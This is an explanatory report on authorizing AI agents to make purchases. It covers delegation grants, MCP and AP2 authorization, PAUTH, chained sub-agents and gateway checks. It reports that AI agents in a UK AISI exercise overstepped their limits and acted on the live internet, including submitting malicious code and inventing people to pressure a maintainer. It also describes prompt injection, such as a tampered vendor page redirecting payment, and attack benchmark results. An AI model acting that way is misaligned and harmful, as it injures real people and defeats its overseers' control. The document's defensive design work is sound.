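The login service uses the `resource` line to mark the token as meant for the purchasing system, so other services will reject it. Under RFC 9396, that line doesn't affect how the login service reads the record, so the record repeats the system's name under `locations`. Once Dana approves, the login service stores the record as grant 318, and each of the agent's ten-minute tokens refers to it.

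RFC 9396 requires only the `type` field and suggests a few common ones, including `actions` and `locations`. The agency's developers must define what a "subscription_renewal" record may contain and what each field means, and the login service must refuse any record that doesn't fit. They must also decide what a missing field means. If omitting `max_total` means "no limit", one forgotten line could cost a great deal, so the definition should make every limit mandatory.

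No federal rule requires this format. Dana's agency must enforce limits under AC-3 (access enforcement) and AC-6 (least privilege), but it can choose how to write them.

### Why the total and the count matter

Let $x_i$ be the price of the agent's $i$-th order and $n_v$ the number of orders it places with vendor $v$. Dana's grant requires

$$x_i \le 4{,}000, \qquad \sum_i x_i \le 7{,}000, \qquad n_v \le 1$$

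If the grant contained only the first condition, it would cap each order at $4,000 but would not limit the number of orders or the total spent. An agent stuck in a loop that placed one order a minute could place 2,880 orders in 48 hours, worth up to $11.52 million, while complying with the cap on every order.

Limiting the agent to one order per vendor reduces the most it can spend to $8,000, and the cap on total spending reduces that to $7,000. Without the limit on orders, the cap would still let the agent buy two copies of the same subscription at $3,500 each.

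To enforce the total, the purchasing system needs a reliable tally of the agent's orders under the grant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and identified the two main unresolved gaps as limits on totals and the enforcement of limits while the agent runs.

### Connecting through MCP

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so the agency might put an MCP server in front of its purchasing system. The current version is dated July 28, 2026. The next is due on March 30, 2027, according to the roadmap updated in November (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

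Authorization is optional in MCP. For servers that support it over the web, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth. The agent first calls the server without a token. The server rejects the call and returns the location of the login service to the agent's software. The response should also list the scopes needed. The software then goes through the authorization code flow.

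Two of the rules directly help Dana's agency. The agent's software must use a resource indicator to name the server it will contact, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other service. A token stolen from a minor tool therefore won't work on the purchasing system. The server also can't pass the agent's token on to another service.

The rules on scopes are looser. If the server doesn't name the scopes it needs, the agent's software requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to be minimal, but nothing in the protocol makes it so. If the agent later tries something its token doesn't cover, the server should respond with the missing scopes. The software should then request a new token for those scopes and all the ones it requested before. If $S_k$ is the set of scopes after $k$ requests and $R_k$ is what the server says is missing, then

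$$S_{k+1} = S_k \cup R_k$$

An agent's set of scopes can only grow during a task. The agent might start by reading quotes, then request permission to create orders and then to edit vendors. Dana might find each request reasonable and still approve far more than she intended. The login service can prevent this by refusing any scope outside her grant.

The list of standards behind MCP's authorization rules doesn't include RFC 9396, so an agent's MCP software may have no way to send Dana's record. The agency can instead have the software request an ordinary scope, such as "orders.create", and have the login service attach grant 318 to the token.

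The July version also removed sessions, which let a server remember a connection from one call to the next. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that needs to remember something now gives the agent's software a reference, which comes back as an ordinary argument in later calls. Dana's agency shouldn't track the running total this way, because a manipulated agent could send a different reference and start again from zero. It should record the total under the grant number in the token, which the agent can't change.

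According to the roadmap, MCP authorization "assumes a person with a browser at consent time". This works for Dana, who approves the terms before she leaves, but not for an agent that starts work at night without a request from any particular person. The maintainers plan to add a standard way to recognize an agent's own identity, token exchange for passing on narrower authority, and DPoP.

### Signed payment mandates

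Dana's record works inside her agency because the agency controls both the login service and the purchasing system. But a shopper's agent deals with shops and card companies that can't access the shopper's login service. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this situation in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance. The current version, 0.2, adds support for payments while the person is away.

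AP2 puts the grant into signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. In Agent Payments Protocol's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, each kind can be open, containing the person's limits, or closed, containing one final purchase. If Dana used AP2 for a renewal, it would go like this:

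1. Her agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code and not a language model, shows her the limits. She authenticates and signs. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so no other program can use them.
3. The agent assembles an order, and the vendor signs it.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order and sends them along with the open ones.
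5. The vendor checks the product against Dana's limits. The company that provides the payment card checks the price and the payee.

The agent uses SD-JWT's selective disclosure to show each recipient only the limits that recipient needs to see. The vendor can check that it is on Dana's list without learning who else is.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) documentation assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. An injected instruction may still make the agent choose badly, but the signed limits cap the damage.

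AP2 has separate limits for the size of one payment, the total amount spent and the number of payments. To enforce the limit on the total, the payment side must add each request to everything the agent has already spent under the same mandate. The two vendors then don't need to tell each other how much the agent has spent with them.

Dana's particular total is hard to express in AP2, though, because product limits apply to a single checkout. Two vendors would need two open checkout mandates, each with its own open payment mandate that counts only its own spending. She could set limits of $4,000 for one vendor and $3,000 for the other, but then a $3,100 renewal from the second would fail even if the first had cost only $3,800. She could instead drop the product limits and use one budget for both, but then her agent could order the wrong product.

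AP2's protection against double spending is also weaker than it looks, because it binds only the agent, the one participant the protocol assumes to be an attacker. When a mandate is meant for a single purchase, the agent must not sign a second order until it receives a receipt rejecting the first. The payment companies "may" reject overlapping orders but don't have to.

The documentation's units could also mislead a developer. It defines the limit on one payment as a whole number of cents, but its example is 100.50. It gives no unit for the total, and the example is 1000.00. A developer who entered 4000 for Dana's limit per payment would have set it at $40, and one who entered 700000 for her total might have set it at $700,000.

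### Turning a request into a grant

People write requests in everyday language, not in the form of Dana's record. She might type, "Renew the diagram and survey tools for another year, max 4k each, 7 total." A language model can draft the record from that sentence. Ordinary software can then look up the vendor numbers, reject impossible values and check that Dana herself is allowed to spend the money. She reviews the finished record and authenticates to approve it.

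The draft can be wrong in several ways. The model may interpret "7 total" as seven orders instead of $7,000. Dana didn't say to renew each tool only once, because a colleague wouldn't need to be told. "The survey tool" is ambiguous if the agency has two. A request may also refer to outside text, such as "renew everything on the list Luis emailed", which lets anyone who can alter that email write part of the grant.

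The approval screen is the last chance to catch these mistakes, so it should display the record itself. If the model also writes the summary, the limits it describes can differ from the ones it submits. The screen should also show missing limits explicitly, with a line such as "Number of orders: unlimited", which Dana is much more likely to notice than a missing line.

Under AP2, the agent repeats back its interpretation of the person's request before buying in their absence, but the specification doesn't cover how to draft a mandate. A valid signature therefore proves only that Dana approved the limits shown on the screen.

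*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, an earlier paper by South and several colleagues (2025), proposes translating natural-language permissions into access rules that people can audit. It also proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect with three tokens. One identifies the person, one describes the agent, and a delegation token links the two and contains the limits. A service that receives the tokens can check who delegated authority, to which agent, and how much. The paper is a design proposal, so it does not measure how often the translation would go wrong.

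### PAUTH

Sharma and colleagues propose a system, PAUTH (Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization), that needs no separate grant. The user signs the text of the task, and each service works out from that text which calls to expect. In one example, the user wants the agent to pay off a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account, but only if the balance is above $1,000.

Chase's own language model translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. That model sees only the signed task and a list of the available tools, so a malicious web page can't reach it. Ordinary software then extracts the part of the program that determines the transfer and turns it into a rule. If $b$ is the balance, Chase should accept a transfer only if

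$$b > 1{,}000, \qquad \text{amount} = \frac{b}{4}, \qquad \text{recipient} = \text{the Citi account}$$

Chase can't trust the agent to report the balance $b$ honestly, so Citi signs the balance and a note of which call produced it. The paper calls this signed data an envelope. The agent attaches the envelope to its request. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user first.

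To test PAUTH, Sharma and colleagues extended AgentDojo, a public framework for testing attacks on agents, to cover 100 tasks in banking, Slack messaging, office work, travel and shopping. They added 634 calls that a faithful agent wouldn't make. Some changed an amount or a recipient, some used a tool that the task didn't need, and some skipped a condition. They ran the tests in AgentDojo and on OpenClaw, a separate agent system, and used GPT-4.1 for most of the translation.

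PAUTH stopped all 634 calls. With the original wording, it let 71 of the 100 tasks run without interruption and sent the other 29 back to the user for approval. After the researchers rewrote the vague tasks, all 100 ran without interruption. For example, one original task said to update the rent payment, and the rewritten version gave the new amount, $1,200.

These results are good, but the test material was favorable, as the paper acknowledges. A correct rule stops bad calls by exact comparison, so the 634 calls mainly test whether the model translated 100 tasks correctly. Finding no errors in 100 tasks is still compatible with a true error rate of around 3% on similar tasks. None of the three kinds of bad call involves repeating a permitted one, so the results don't show whether an agent could make the same correct payment twice, which is the weakness of a cap without a count.

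Rewriting a vague task moves some of the risk to an earlier step. If the task refers to an address in a file, PAUTH suggests that the agent look up the address, insert it into the task's text and highlight it for the user to confirm. An attacker who has altered the file can then succeed if the user confirms the address without checking it carefully.

Every service involved also reads the whole task. If Dana's vendors used PAUTH, each would learn who the other was and that she was willing to pay up to $4,000. A vendor planning to quote $3,100 might then quote more. AP2 avoids most of this because the price limit is in the payment mandate, which doesn't go to the shop.

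### Is OAuth with extensions enough?

MCP's maintainers plan to build agent identity and delegation on existing standards, including OAuth, and to work with the groups that write them (Model Context Protocol, *The New MCP Roadmap*, 2026). South and colleagues (2025) also extend OAuth. The practical argument for this is strong because agencies and vendors already run OAuth software and have staff who understand it. Tabata points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) that an MCP deployment may also span several systems and organizations. A replacement for OAuth would have to work in all of them.

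Sharma and colleagues consider OAuth structurally unfit for agents. They argue that no list of scopes can cover every combination of values, and that some values don't exist when the user gives consent. Nobody can write "a quarter of my Citi balance" into a scope in advance. They think Rich Authorization Requests help little, because each call would still need its own record with exact values, and users would again have to approve every step.

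That last objection is overstated. Dana's record covers two orders with one approval, and it contains limits in the fields where the exact prices will later go. RFC 9396 lets the agency define such fields. The objection about computed values is stronger. An agency could define a record type that means "pay the amount in the vendor's signed quote", but it would then have to build much of PAUTH's checking inside an OAuth request.

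Whether to use signed values depends mostly on how far a fixed cap could exceed the correct amount. Suppose Dana's vendors quote $3,100 and $2,900. Her $7,000 total exceeds the correct amount by $1,000, so a manipulated agent could overspend by at most that much, and only on the two products she chose. Asking both vendors to adopt PAUTH to protect that $1,000 would make little sense. For the credit card payment, the correct amount might be $300 one month and $3,000 the next. A cap high enough for the second month would let the agent pay ten times the correct amount in the first. Signed values are worth the trouble in cases like that, particularly when the two services belong to different companies.

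For Dana's errand, OAuth with the two extensions is enough, provided the purchasing system keeps the tally.

Whichever method an agency chooses, very narrow grants have a cost. Suppose each of the eight limits in a grant has a 5% chance of being too tight for a legitimate errand, independently of the others. The chance that the errand finishes without interruption is

$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66$$

About a third of errands would stop partway, so an agency whose staff create 50,000 grants a year would have roughly 17,000 extra requests for approval. Staff who receive that many may start approving them by reflex, or write looser grants to avoid them. PAUTH's 29 interrupted tasks suggest that the problem occurs even when the software works as intended. MCP's rules address part of the problem by advising servers to list all the scopes an operation needs at once, so that the user doesn't have to approve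 them one at a time.

Some limits can be looser than others. Dana knows which vendors and products she wants and that she wants one order from each, so strict limits on those should rarely block a legitimate renewal. She is less certain of the prices. If the diagram tool cost $3,600 last year, a $3,600 cap would block the renewal after any increase, so her $4,000 cap leaves room for a rise of 11%.

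## Passing authority on to other agents

Dana's grant contains the line `"may_delegate": false`, so renewal agent 07 cannot pass its authority to other agents. Many agents, however, work in groups. An orchestrator agent plans a job, divides it and gives the parts to sub-agents, which may divide their parts again. If Dana changes the value to `true`, agent 07 can have agent 12 read the vendors' quotes and agents 15 and 16 order one subscription each.

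Dividing the errand among agents can make it safer. Agent 12 reads pages written by strangers, but it can't spend money. If one of those pages contains a hidden instruction to buy a three-year plan, the most Agent 12 can do is pass bad information to the other agents.

Each handover can also lose information or limits. If agent 07 lends agent 15 its own token, the log shows only agent 07, and nobody can tell which agent placed the order. If agent 15 logs in as itself, with no reference to Dana, the log no longer links the order to a person. If agent 07 shortens the request to "order SURVEY-10", it leaves out the purpose, which is only to renew what the agency already has. If agent 15 simply receives permission to create orders, it has none of Dana's limits.

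Dana's agency must follow AC-6 (least privilege) however many software agents are involved, but no federal rule specifies how to prevent these losses. The methods below are all voluntary, and most are unfinished.

### Attenuation and the shared budget

Attenuation means narrowing authority each time someone passes it on. Let $S_0$ be the scope of Dana's grant and $t_0$ its expiry, and let $S_i$ and $t_i$ be the scope and expiry that the $i$-th agent in the chain receives. At every handover,

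$$S_{i+1} \subseteq S_i, \qquad t_{i+1} \le t_i$$

Under this rule, the last agent can do only what Dana allowed, however long the chain gets. Agent 07 could pass on all of its authority, but least privilege requires it to give less. Agent 15 only needs to create one order with one vendor this afternoon. Agent 12 needs no access to the purchasing system, so it receives no part of the grant.

The rule does not keep the agents' combined spending within a budget. Suppose agents 15 and 16 each receive a full copy of Dana's grant, including the $7,000 total and the limit of one order per vendor. Each copy satisfies the rule because it does not exceed the original grant. But if the purchasing system counts each agent separately, each agent can place a $3,500 order with each of the two vendors. If they do, the agency buys each subscription twice and spends $14,000. With ten sub-agents, it could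 spend $70,000.

One solution is to divide the money. If $B$ is the total, $s$ is what the agents have already spent and $b_j$ is the share of the $j$-th sub-agent, then

$$\sum_j b_j \le B - s$$

Nobody has to keep a central count, but one agent can hold unspent money while another runs short, as happens with AP2's separate budgets.

The other solution is for the purchasing system to charge every sub-agent's order to the single tally it already keeps under grant 318. The system must check and record each order in a single step. If orders for $3,800 and $3,700 arrive together and the system checks both before recording either, each will seem to fit within the limit, even though they total $7,500.

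### Token exchange

The agency's login service can already support a chain of agents through OAuth's token exchange, which has been a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force since January 2020. Agent 15 sends the login service two tokens. The subject token represents Dana, and the actor token identifies agent 15. The login service returns a new token, which might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
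  "aud": "urn:example:purchasing",
  "scope": "orders.create",
  "grant": "318",
  "act": {
    "sub": "order-agent-15",
    "act": { "sub": "renewal-agent-07" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` names the agent making the request, and the inner one names the agent before it. A related field, `may_act`, controls who can join the chain. If the subject token's `may_act` field names agent 15, the login service can refuse anyone else's request to exchange that token.

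The inner names only record who acted earlier. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues call these earlier actors "informational only" and forbid the receiving system to base access decisions on them. The standard also doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. It suggests limited scopes and short lifetimes as protection against abuse, but lets whoever runs the login service decide what tokens contain. Dana's agency would have to program its own login service to enforce the attenuation rule.

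A vendor can check this chain only if it trusts the agency's login service, and even then it may not know how to read the chain. McGuinness (2026) points out that existing specifications have no consistent way to describe actors across different kinds of token, and proposes one in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual's draft from April.

### Transaction Tokens

Once agent 15's order reaches the purchasing system, several internal services may handle it. One checks the budget, another looks up the vendor and a third arranges payment. If they all receive the agent's access token, an attacker who controls any of them can use the token for something other than the order.

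Transaction Tokens are meant for this part of the order's path. The service that receives the order exchanges the access token for a short-lived signed token that describes a single transaction, such as one order from vendor V-1042 for DIAGRAM-25 at $3,800. Every later service checks the token and passes it on unchanged. If the vendor lookup service changes the price in the token to $38,000, the signature no longer matches.

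In *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), each trust domain (a group of systems under common security rules) has exactly one service that issues transaction tokens. That service can give a token less authority than the agent's access token, but nobody can narrow the token after that. Systems outside the domain must not accept its tokens, so the tokens are no use to an outside vendor.

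The draft also allows a Transaction Token to expire later than the token it replaces, if the issuing service's policy permits. An order that arrives at 2:59 p.m. on the last day of Dana's grant could then finish a few minutes after 3 p.m. This breaks the rule on expiry, although it's reasonable for an order already in progress. The agency should make a deliberate decision about whether to allow it.

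The latest version of the draft is dated July 30, 2026. The working group has reached consensus on it but hasn't finished the paperwork for publication. A separate individual draft, *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), proposes replacing the token whenever work moves from one agent to another while preserving the original identity.

### Tokens that the holder can narrow

With token exchange, agent 07 depends on the login service every time it wants to give a sub-agent less authority. A macaroon lets it do the narrowing alone. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built this kind of token from HMACs, which are digests that only someone with a secret key can compute. The purchasing system has a secret key $K$ and issues agent 07 a token with the identifier $m$ and the signature

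$$\sigma_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, m)$$

To add a condition $c_i$, the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

$$\sigma_i = \text{HMAC}(\sigma_{i-1}, c_i)$$

Agent 07 might add $c_1$, "vendor V-1042 only", and $c_2$, "before 5 p.m." It gives agent 15 the identifier, both conditions and $\sigma_2$, but not $\sigma_0$. Agent 15 can add a third condition, but it can't remove the second, because it can't compute $\sigma_1$ from $\sigma_2$. The purchasing system repeats the calculation from $K$ and checks that the order meets every condition.

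The expiry rule is then enforced automatically, because the effective expiry is the earliest of the original time and any that holders have added, according to Madden's (2024) slides on using macaroons with OAuth. Budgets are harder to enforce because Agent 07 can hand out any number of copies without notifying the purchasing system. Only a central tally will stop combined spending under the copies from exceeding $7,000.

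Any system that can check a macaroon must have $K$ and could therefore forge one. This is harmless when the purchasing system checks its own tokens, but the agency couldn't safely give $K$ to two vendors. Macaroons also don't show who added a condition, and Madden lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them. Biscuit, a newer format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures, so a vendor can check a token without being able to make one.

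### Signed delegation chains

The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds on Biscuit and adds a signature from each agent. *AIP* (Prakash, March 2026) describes a token that grows by one block at every handover. In Prakash's example, a person's system signs the first block, which allows searching and email, a budget of 500 cents and at most three handovers, all within 30 minutes. The orchestrator adds a second block that gives a research agent only the search tool and 100 cents. The search service checks both signatures and confirms that the second block grants no more authority than the first.

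AIP is also meant to preserve the purpose of each handover. Every handover must include a written reason (in the example, a research query about climate policy trends), and a verifier must reject a token without one. The verifier checks only that the field is not empty, so a manipulated agent can invent a reason.

The verifier finds an agent's public key on the agent's website or in its identifier, so two organizations don't need a shared login service. But a vendor would still need some other reason to believe that the key on the first block belongs to Dana's agency.

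Prakash ran 600 attacks, 100 of each of six kinds, and AIP rejected all of them. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. They didn't stop handovers beyond the permitted depth or handovers without a stated reason, because they have no fields for either. Repeating an attack 100 times adds little when the software gives the same answer each time. The speed results are more useful. In ten runs with a real language model, AIP took about 2.4 milliseconds of a 2.7-second task.

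None of the attacks tested a shared budget, and AIP alone would fail such a test. The budget in each block caps spending under that token only, and Prakash leaves it to other software to add up the spending across tokens, so agents 15 and 16 could both hold valid tokens for $7,000.

Prakash argues that OAuth can't handle passing authority between agents. The better argument for this is that an OAuth token's holder can't narrow the token's authority without going back to the login service. Prakash relies partly on the claim that token exchange keeps no record of the original chain of delegation, which is wrong when the login service uses nested `act` fields.

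| Method | Who can narrow authority | Who can verify the chain | Across organizations | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | The login service | Any system that trusts the login service | Needs an agreement between them | Proposed Standard |
| Transaction Tokens | The issuing service, once | Services in the same trust domain | Not accepted | Draft |
| Macaroons | Any holder | Systems with the secret key, which see conditions but not names | Risky, because verifiers can forge tokens | Published design, no standard |
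| AIP | Any holder, by adding a signed block | Anyone with the signers' public keys | Works if the vendor trusts the first key | Research prototype |

### Recording a chain does not narrow it

An agency could adopt nested `act` fields, log every agent's name and still let agent 15 do everything Dana can. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, August 2026) makes this its main criticism of existing delegation standards, which record who acted for whom but don't compute a smaller scope at each step or account for what the agents have already done.

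Muruaga's alternative puts a gateway between the agents and their tools. The gateway holds a signed record of the session that the agents can't change. When agent 07 appoints agent 15, the gateway works out the new scope by combining agent 07's scope with the one the agency has set for ordering agents. Let $R$ be the resources an agent may use and $X$ the combinations of actions it must not carry out, and let "role" mark the agency's scope for ordering agents. Agent 15 then receives

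$$R_{15} = R_{07} \cap R_{\text{role}}, \qquad X_{15} = X_{07} \cup X_{\text{role}}$$

The gateway narrows the permitted types of action and classes of data in the same way as it narrows the resources. It can remove permissions and add prohibitions, but never the reverse. It also limits the number of handovers, the computing cost and the amount of irreversible damage, and each sub-agent inherits a record of what its parent has already used up. Muruaga proves from these rules that the harm an agent could do never increases from one step of a chain to the next.

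However, the proof covers only one chain at a time. Agents 15 and 16 are on separate branches, so if both inherit a record of zero spending and nobody combines their later orders, the agency can still lose $14,000 even though each chain satisfies the theorem. To prevent this, the gateway has to keep one count for the whole session.

Muruaga tested the design on 99 invented chains of two to eight handovers, and the gateway made the expected decision every time. The larger tests used public collections of attacks. In one of these tests, Muruaga assumed that the attacker already controlled the model and inserted the harmful call right after the agent's first legitimate one. This is a good way to test a gateway because the result depends little on how well the model resists manipulation.

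| Attack | Succeeded without the gateway | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out (AgentDojo) | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Altering records or bookings (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Stealing data (InjecAgent, 544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm from a single action (InjecAgent, 510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |

The last row matters most for Dana. The gateway checks the type of an action and what it affects, but not details such as the price, so it would accept an order at an absurd price from any vendor the agent may order from. Muruaga leaves such details to other checks, so Dana's agency would still need the limits in grant 318.

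The 0% results depend on someone having listed the right combinations in advance. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the list for InjecAgent, the success rate for data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. Muruaga also wrote the lists knowing which kinds of attack the tests contained, whereas an agency has to guess which kinds it will face. The protection also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approval for risky actions and by 13.9 points without it.

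Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, a June paper from a Huawei research center in Germany, keep the chain in a central graph of relationships instead of in tokens. Suppose Alice can view a folder and delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to a document reader. The system lets the reader open the folder only if two conditions hold:

- an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from someone who can view the folder to the reader
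- the reader has an active session in the part of the organization that the folder belongs to

An agency can add these conditions to its existing access rules without rewriting the rules for people. Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever the system grants an agent access, the agent's chain of delegation starts with a person who has the same permission. If a document contains an instruction to push code to a repository, and the agent reading it tries to comply, the attempt fails because that agent has no delegation for the repository.

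The tests measured speed but not resistance to attack. In the largest case, with 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds. The average check took 2.2 times as long as it did without the agents, so a minority of checks were much slower. The simulated chains were short, with at most two handovers after the first agent.

Their proof compares an agent with the person at the start of the chain, but not with the agent that appointed it. If an administrator gives the reader, but not the planner, a session in the finance department, the reader may open finance folders that Alice can open and the planner can't. Ibrahim and Li leave the formal treatment of attenuation to future work. Their system illustrates Muruaga's complaint, since it checks the whole chain but doesn't guarantee that each step is narrower.

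### Harmless actions that do harm together

To renew the subscriptions, the agents have to read both vendors' quotes and communicate with both vendors. Together, these permissions let a manipulated agent tell one vendor what the other charges. With sub-agents, the same leak can happen without any single agent both reading the price and sending it to the other vendor. Agent 12 reads the price from V-1042 and passes it to agent 16, which puts it in a message to V-2210, so a check that considers each agent separately doesn't detect the leak.

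Muruaga's gateway keeps one history for the whole session. If the agency has forbidden the pair "read confidential data" and "send a message outside", the gateway blocks the second action once any agent in the chain has done the first. An attacker can try an indirect route, such as reading a document, copying it to another file and sending that file to a colleague. No pair in that sequence is forbidden, so to block it the agency has to list the three steps in order. The gateway deletes its history when the session ends, and in Muruaga's tests an attacker succeeded by reading data in one session and sending it in the next.

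Forbidding agents to read a quote and then contact a vendor would also stop Dana's errand, because agent 16 couldn't contact V-2210 after agent 12 had read its quote. Muruaga lets an agency exempt a pair of actions in advance when the task requires both, but that exemption would also permit the leak. More specific action types would work better. The agency could forbid reading V-1042's quote and then writing to V-2210, and reading V-2210's quote and then writing to V-1042. With 200 vendors there are 39,800 such combinations, but Dana's session needs only these two, and software can generate them from the vendors in her grant.

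### Should long chains be forbidden?

An agency could avoid much of this by banning long chains. Every extra agent is another program that an attacker might compromise and another chance to garble the task. Suppose each handover has a 2% chance of distorting the request, independently of the others. After five handovers, the chance of at least one distortion is

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%$$

Attenuation doesn't prevent misunderstandings, because an agent can misunderstand its task and still stay within its scope. A person investigating a bad order would also have to reconstruct what each agent told the next.

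Several of these designs can already limit how far authority is passed on. Ibrahim and Li use a number $K$, where $K = 0$ forbids an agent to delegate and $K = 1$ allows one further step. AIP allows three handovers unless the first block sets another number. Muruaga suggests reducing the permitted damage to 70% of its previous value at each step, which discourages long chains without banning them. If the same reduction applied to Dana's dollars, $4,900 would remain after one handover and $3,430 after two, which is too little for a $3,800 order.

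A limit on the length of a delegation chain doesn't restrict how many agents work in parallel. With $K = 1$, agent 07 could still appoint 50 sub-agents, each with a copy of the budget. A strict ban on passing authority on may also leave some delegation unrecorded. Agent 07 can place an order that another agent has dictated, even if agent 07's token is tied to its own key, and the log will show only agent 07. If a ban leads developers to build one agent that both reads strangers' pages and spends money, they lose the main security benefit of dividing the work.

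Long chains of agents that can spend money or change records are hard to justify, and an agency should forbid them unless someone can explain what each step adds. It should be more tolerant of chains that only gather information, as long as the information isn't sensitive. Dana gains nothing from using separate ordering agents for two renewals. She can leave `may_delegate` set to false and still let agent 12 read the quotes, because reading them doesn't require her authority.

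## Checking each action and asking a person when it matters

After agent 12 has read the two quotes, renewal agent 07 sends its first order to the purchasing system. The system can verify agent 07's certificate, its token and grant 318, but none of these proves that the order is right. Permissions limit what an agent can reach, but within those limits it can still do something its principal never wanted.

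### Access beyond the task

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered this problem in July 2026. It had run a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 runs went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

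AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to see everything the models could do. No agent broke out of its sandbox, but with this setup they could contact strangers, which nobody had authorized them to do. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the barriers around it.

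The figures don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. One model accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, mostly in a single connected effort, and faulty instructions in some runs made the challenge look impossible to solve without breaking its rules. AISI also can't yet tell when the agents treated their targets as real and when they treated them as part of the test.

The activity began on July 25, and AISI discovered it on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI is now building monitoring that can block an action during a test. Dana's agency needs something similar, because by the time an officer notices a bad order in a log, the agency may have already paid for the order.

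### A check outside the model

The agency can put the check in the gateway between the agent and the purchasing system. For the first renewal, it would work like this:

1. Intercept. The gateway holds the agent's call before it takes effect. This works only if the agent has no other route to the purchasing system.
2. Gather. The gateway collects the facts. The certificate identifies agent 07, the token leads to Dana and grant 318, and the purchasing system's records show that the agent has spent nothing so far.
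3. Decide. Ordinary software compares the order with fixed rules. No language model takes part, so a hidden instruction has nothing to persuade.
4. Allow, refuse or escalate. An order within the grant goes through. The gateway refuses one from a third vendor, and might send one for $4,150 to Dana with a question.
5. Record. The gateway saves the request, the facts it used and the decision.

NIST warns that agents may probe several routes to the same goal, so an agent that is refused permission to place an order one way may try another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a simple defense in which the company's programming agent stops and turns to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. An agency could use this rule with any kind of check.

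The policy decision point decides whether to allow a call, and the policy enforcement point intercepts the call and carries out the decision. Separating them lets an agency write a rule once and apply it in its purchasing system, email and file servers. If each system kept its own copy, staff would have to find and change every copy whenever a rule changed.

The two components need a common format for questions and answers, and the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group has standardized one. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, divide each question into a subject, an action, a resource and an optional context. The gateway could ask about Dana's first renewal in this form, with invented values and property names:

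```
{
  "subject": {
    "type": "agent",
    "id": "renewal-agent-07",
    "properties": { "acting_for": "dana", "grant": "318" }
  },
  "action": { "name": "create_order" },
  "resource": {
    "type": "purchase_order",
    "id": "draft-1",
    "properties": {
      "vendor": "V-1042", "product": "DIAGRAM-25",
      "months": 12, "price": "3800.00", "pay_to": "acct-0192"
    }
  },
  "context": {
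    "time": "2026-12-02T14:12:00-05:00",
    "spent_under_grant": "0.00"
  }
}
```

The decision point returns `{"decision": true}` or `{"decision": false}`. AuthZEN has no third response for "ask a person", but either response can include extra information in its own context. Gazitt and colleagues give an example of a refusal that includes a request for a stronger login. Dana's agency could have its decision point return a refusal with a note that Dana may approve the order. It shouldn't return `true` with the condition "if Dana approves", because the standard allows but doesn't require an enforcement point to reject a response with a condition it can't interpret, so the order might go ahead without her approval.

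AuthZEN has two other gaps that matter for agents. Each authorization request has only one subject, so the agency has to choose its own property name to show that agent 07 is acting for Dana. AuthZEN also leaves it to implementers to decide what the decision point stores between requests, and it treats orders sent in one batch as independent requests, so the purchasing system still has to keep the running total.

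AuthZEN is a finished standard, but a voluntary one. AC-3 still binds Dana's agency, which may connect the components some other way.

### A new bank account on the vendor's page

Suppose the agency pays V-1042 into an account ending in 0192. Someone tampers with the vendor's renewal page, adding a notice that the company has changed banks and customers should now pay an account ending in 7745. Agent 07 reads the notice and prepares a $3,800 order with the new account number.

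| Check | Does it stop the payment? |
|---|---|
| Dana's login, the agent's certificate and the token | No. The request comes from the right agent, acting for the right person. |
| Vendor, product, length, price, total, number of orders and deadline | No. The order is within every limit in grant 318. |
| Permitted actions | Only partly. The agent can't edit the vendor's record, but it can create an order, and the order form has a field for the account. |
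| Account number on file | Yes. 7745 doesn't match 0192. |
| Source of the account number | Yes, if the gateway knows that the number came from a web page. |
| Filter for malicious text | Perhaps not. The notice looks like ordinary business correspondence. |
| Approval by Dana | Only if the screen shows the account and she notices that it has changed. |

The simplest remedy is to remove the account field from the agent's order form. The purchasing system can then pay whichever account the agency's staff have on file, and the agent cannot choose another.

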